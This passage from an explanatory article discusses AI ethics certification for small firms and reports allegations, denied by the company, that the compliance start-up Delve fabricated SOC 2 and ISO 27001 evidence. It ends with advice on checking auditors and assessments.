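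A certificate that satisfies many customers at once is attractive to small firms. The IEEE Standards Association's *How Small Businesses Can Build Trust Through AI Ethics Certification* argues that a firm of 50 people can't spare three of them for an ethics committee, or spend half of a $100,000 technology budget auditing one system. The association has an interest in promoting certification, but the constraints it describes are realistic.

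Some companies sell help getting certificates quickly. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to cut the process from weeks or months to days. One of its founders told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. According to its sales page on AWS Marketplace, Delve can collect evidence, prepare for audits and fill in customers' security questionnaires. The page also lists support for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

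In March 2026, an anonymous former customer accused Delve of fabricating evidence for two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and of sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. In *Delve*, the accuser, DeepDelver, described "pre-populated forms that required you to click 'save'". According to The American Bazaar, Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims.

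The accusations concern data security rather than AI ethics, and they do not prove that Delve did anything wrong. But if they are true, many firms held certificates for work that nobody had done, and some may have believed they were secure. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that firms that relied on flawed certificates could themselves be legally responsible.

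The same could happen with AI certificates, since a service that writes a plausible security policy can also write a plausible impact assessment. A start-up can protect itself by choosing its own auditor and asking what evidence the auditor will examine. Its customers can ask the start-up to name one problem the assessment found and explain what it changed as a result. The five-person team could answer with its career-gap test, which took a day and which the customer could repeat.
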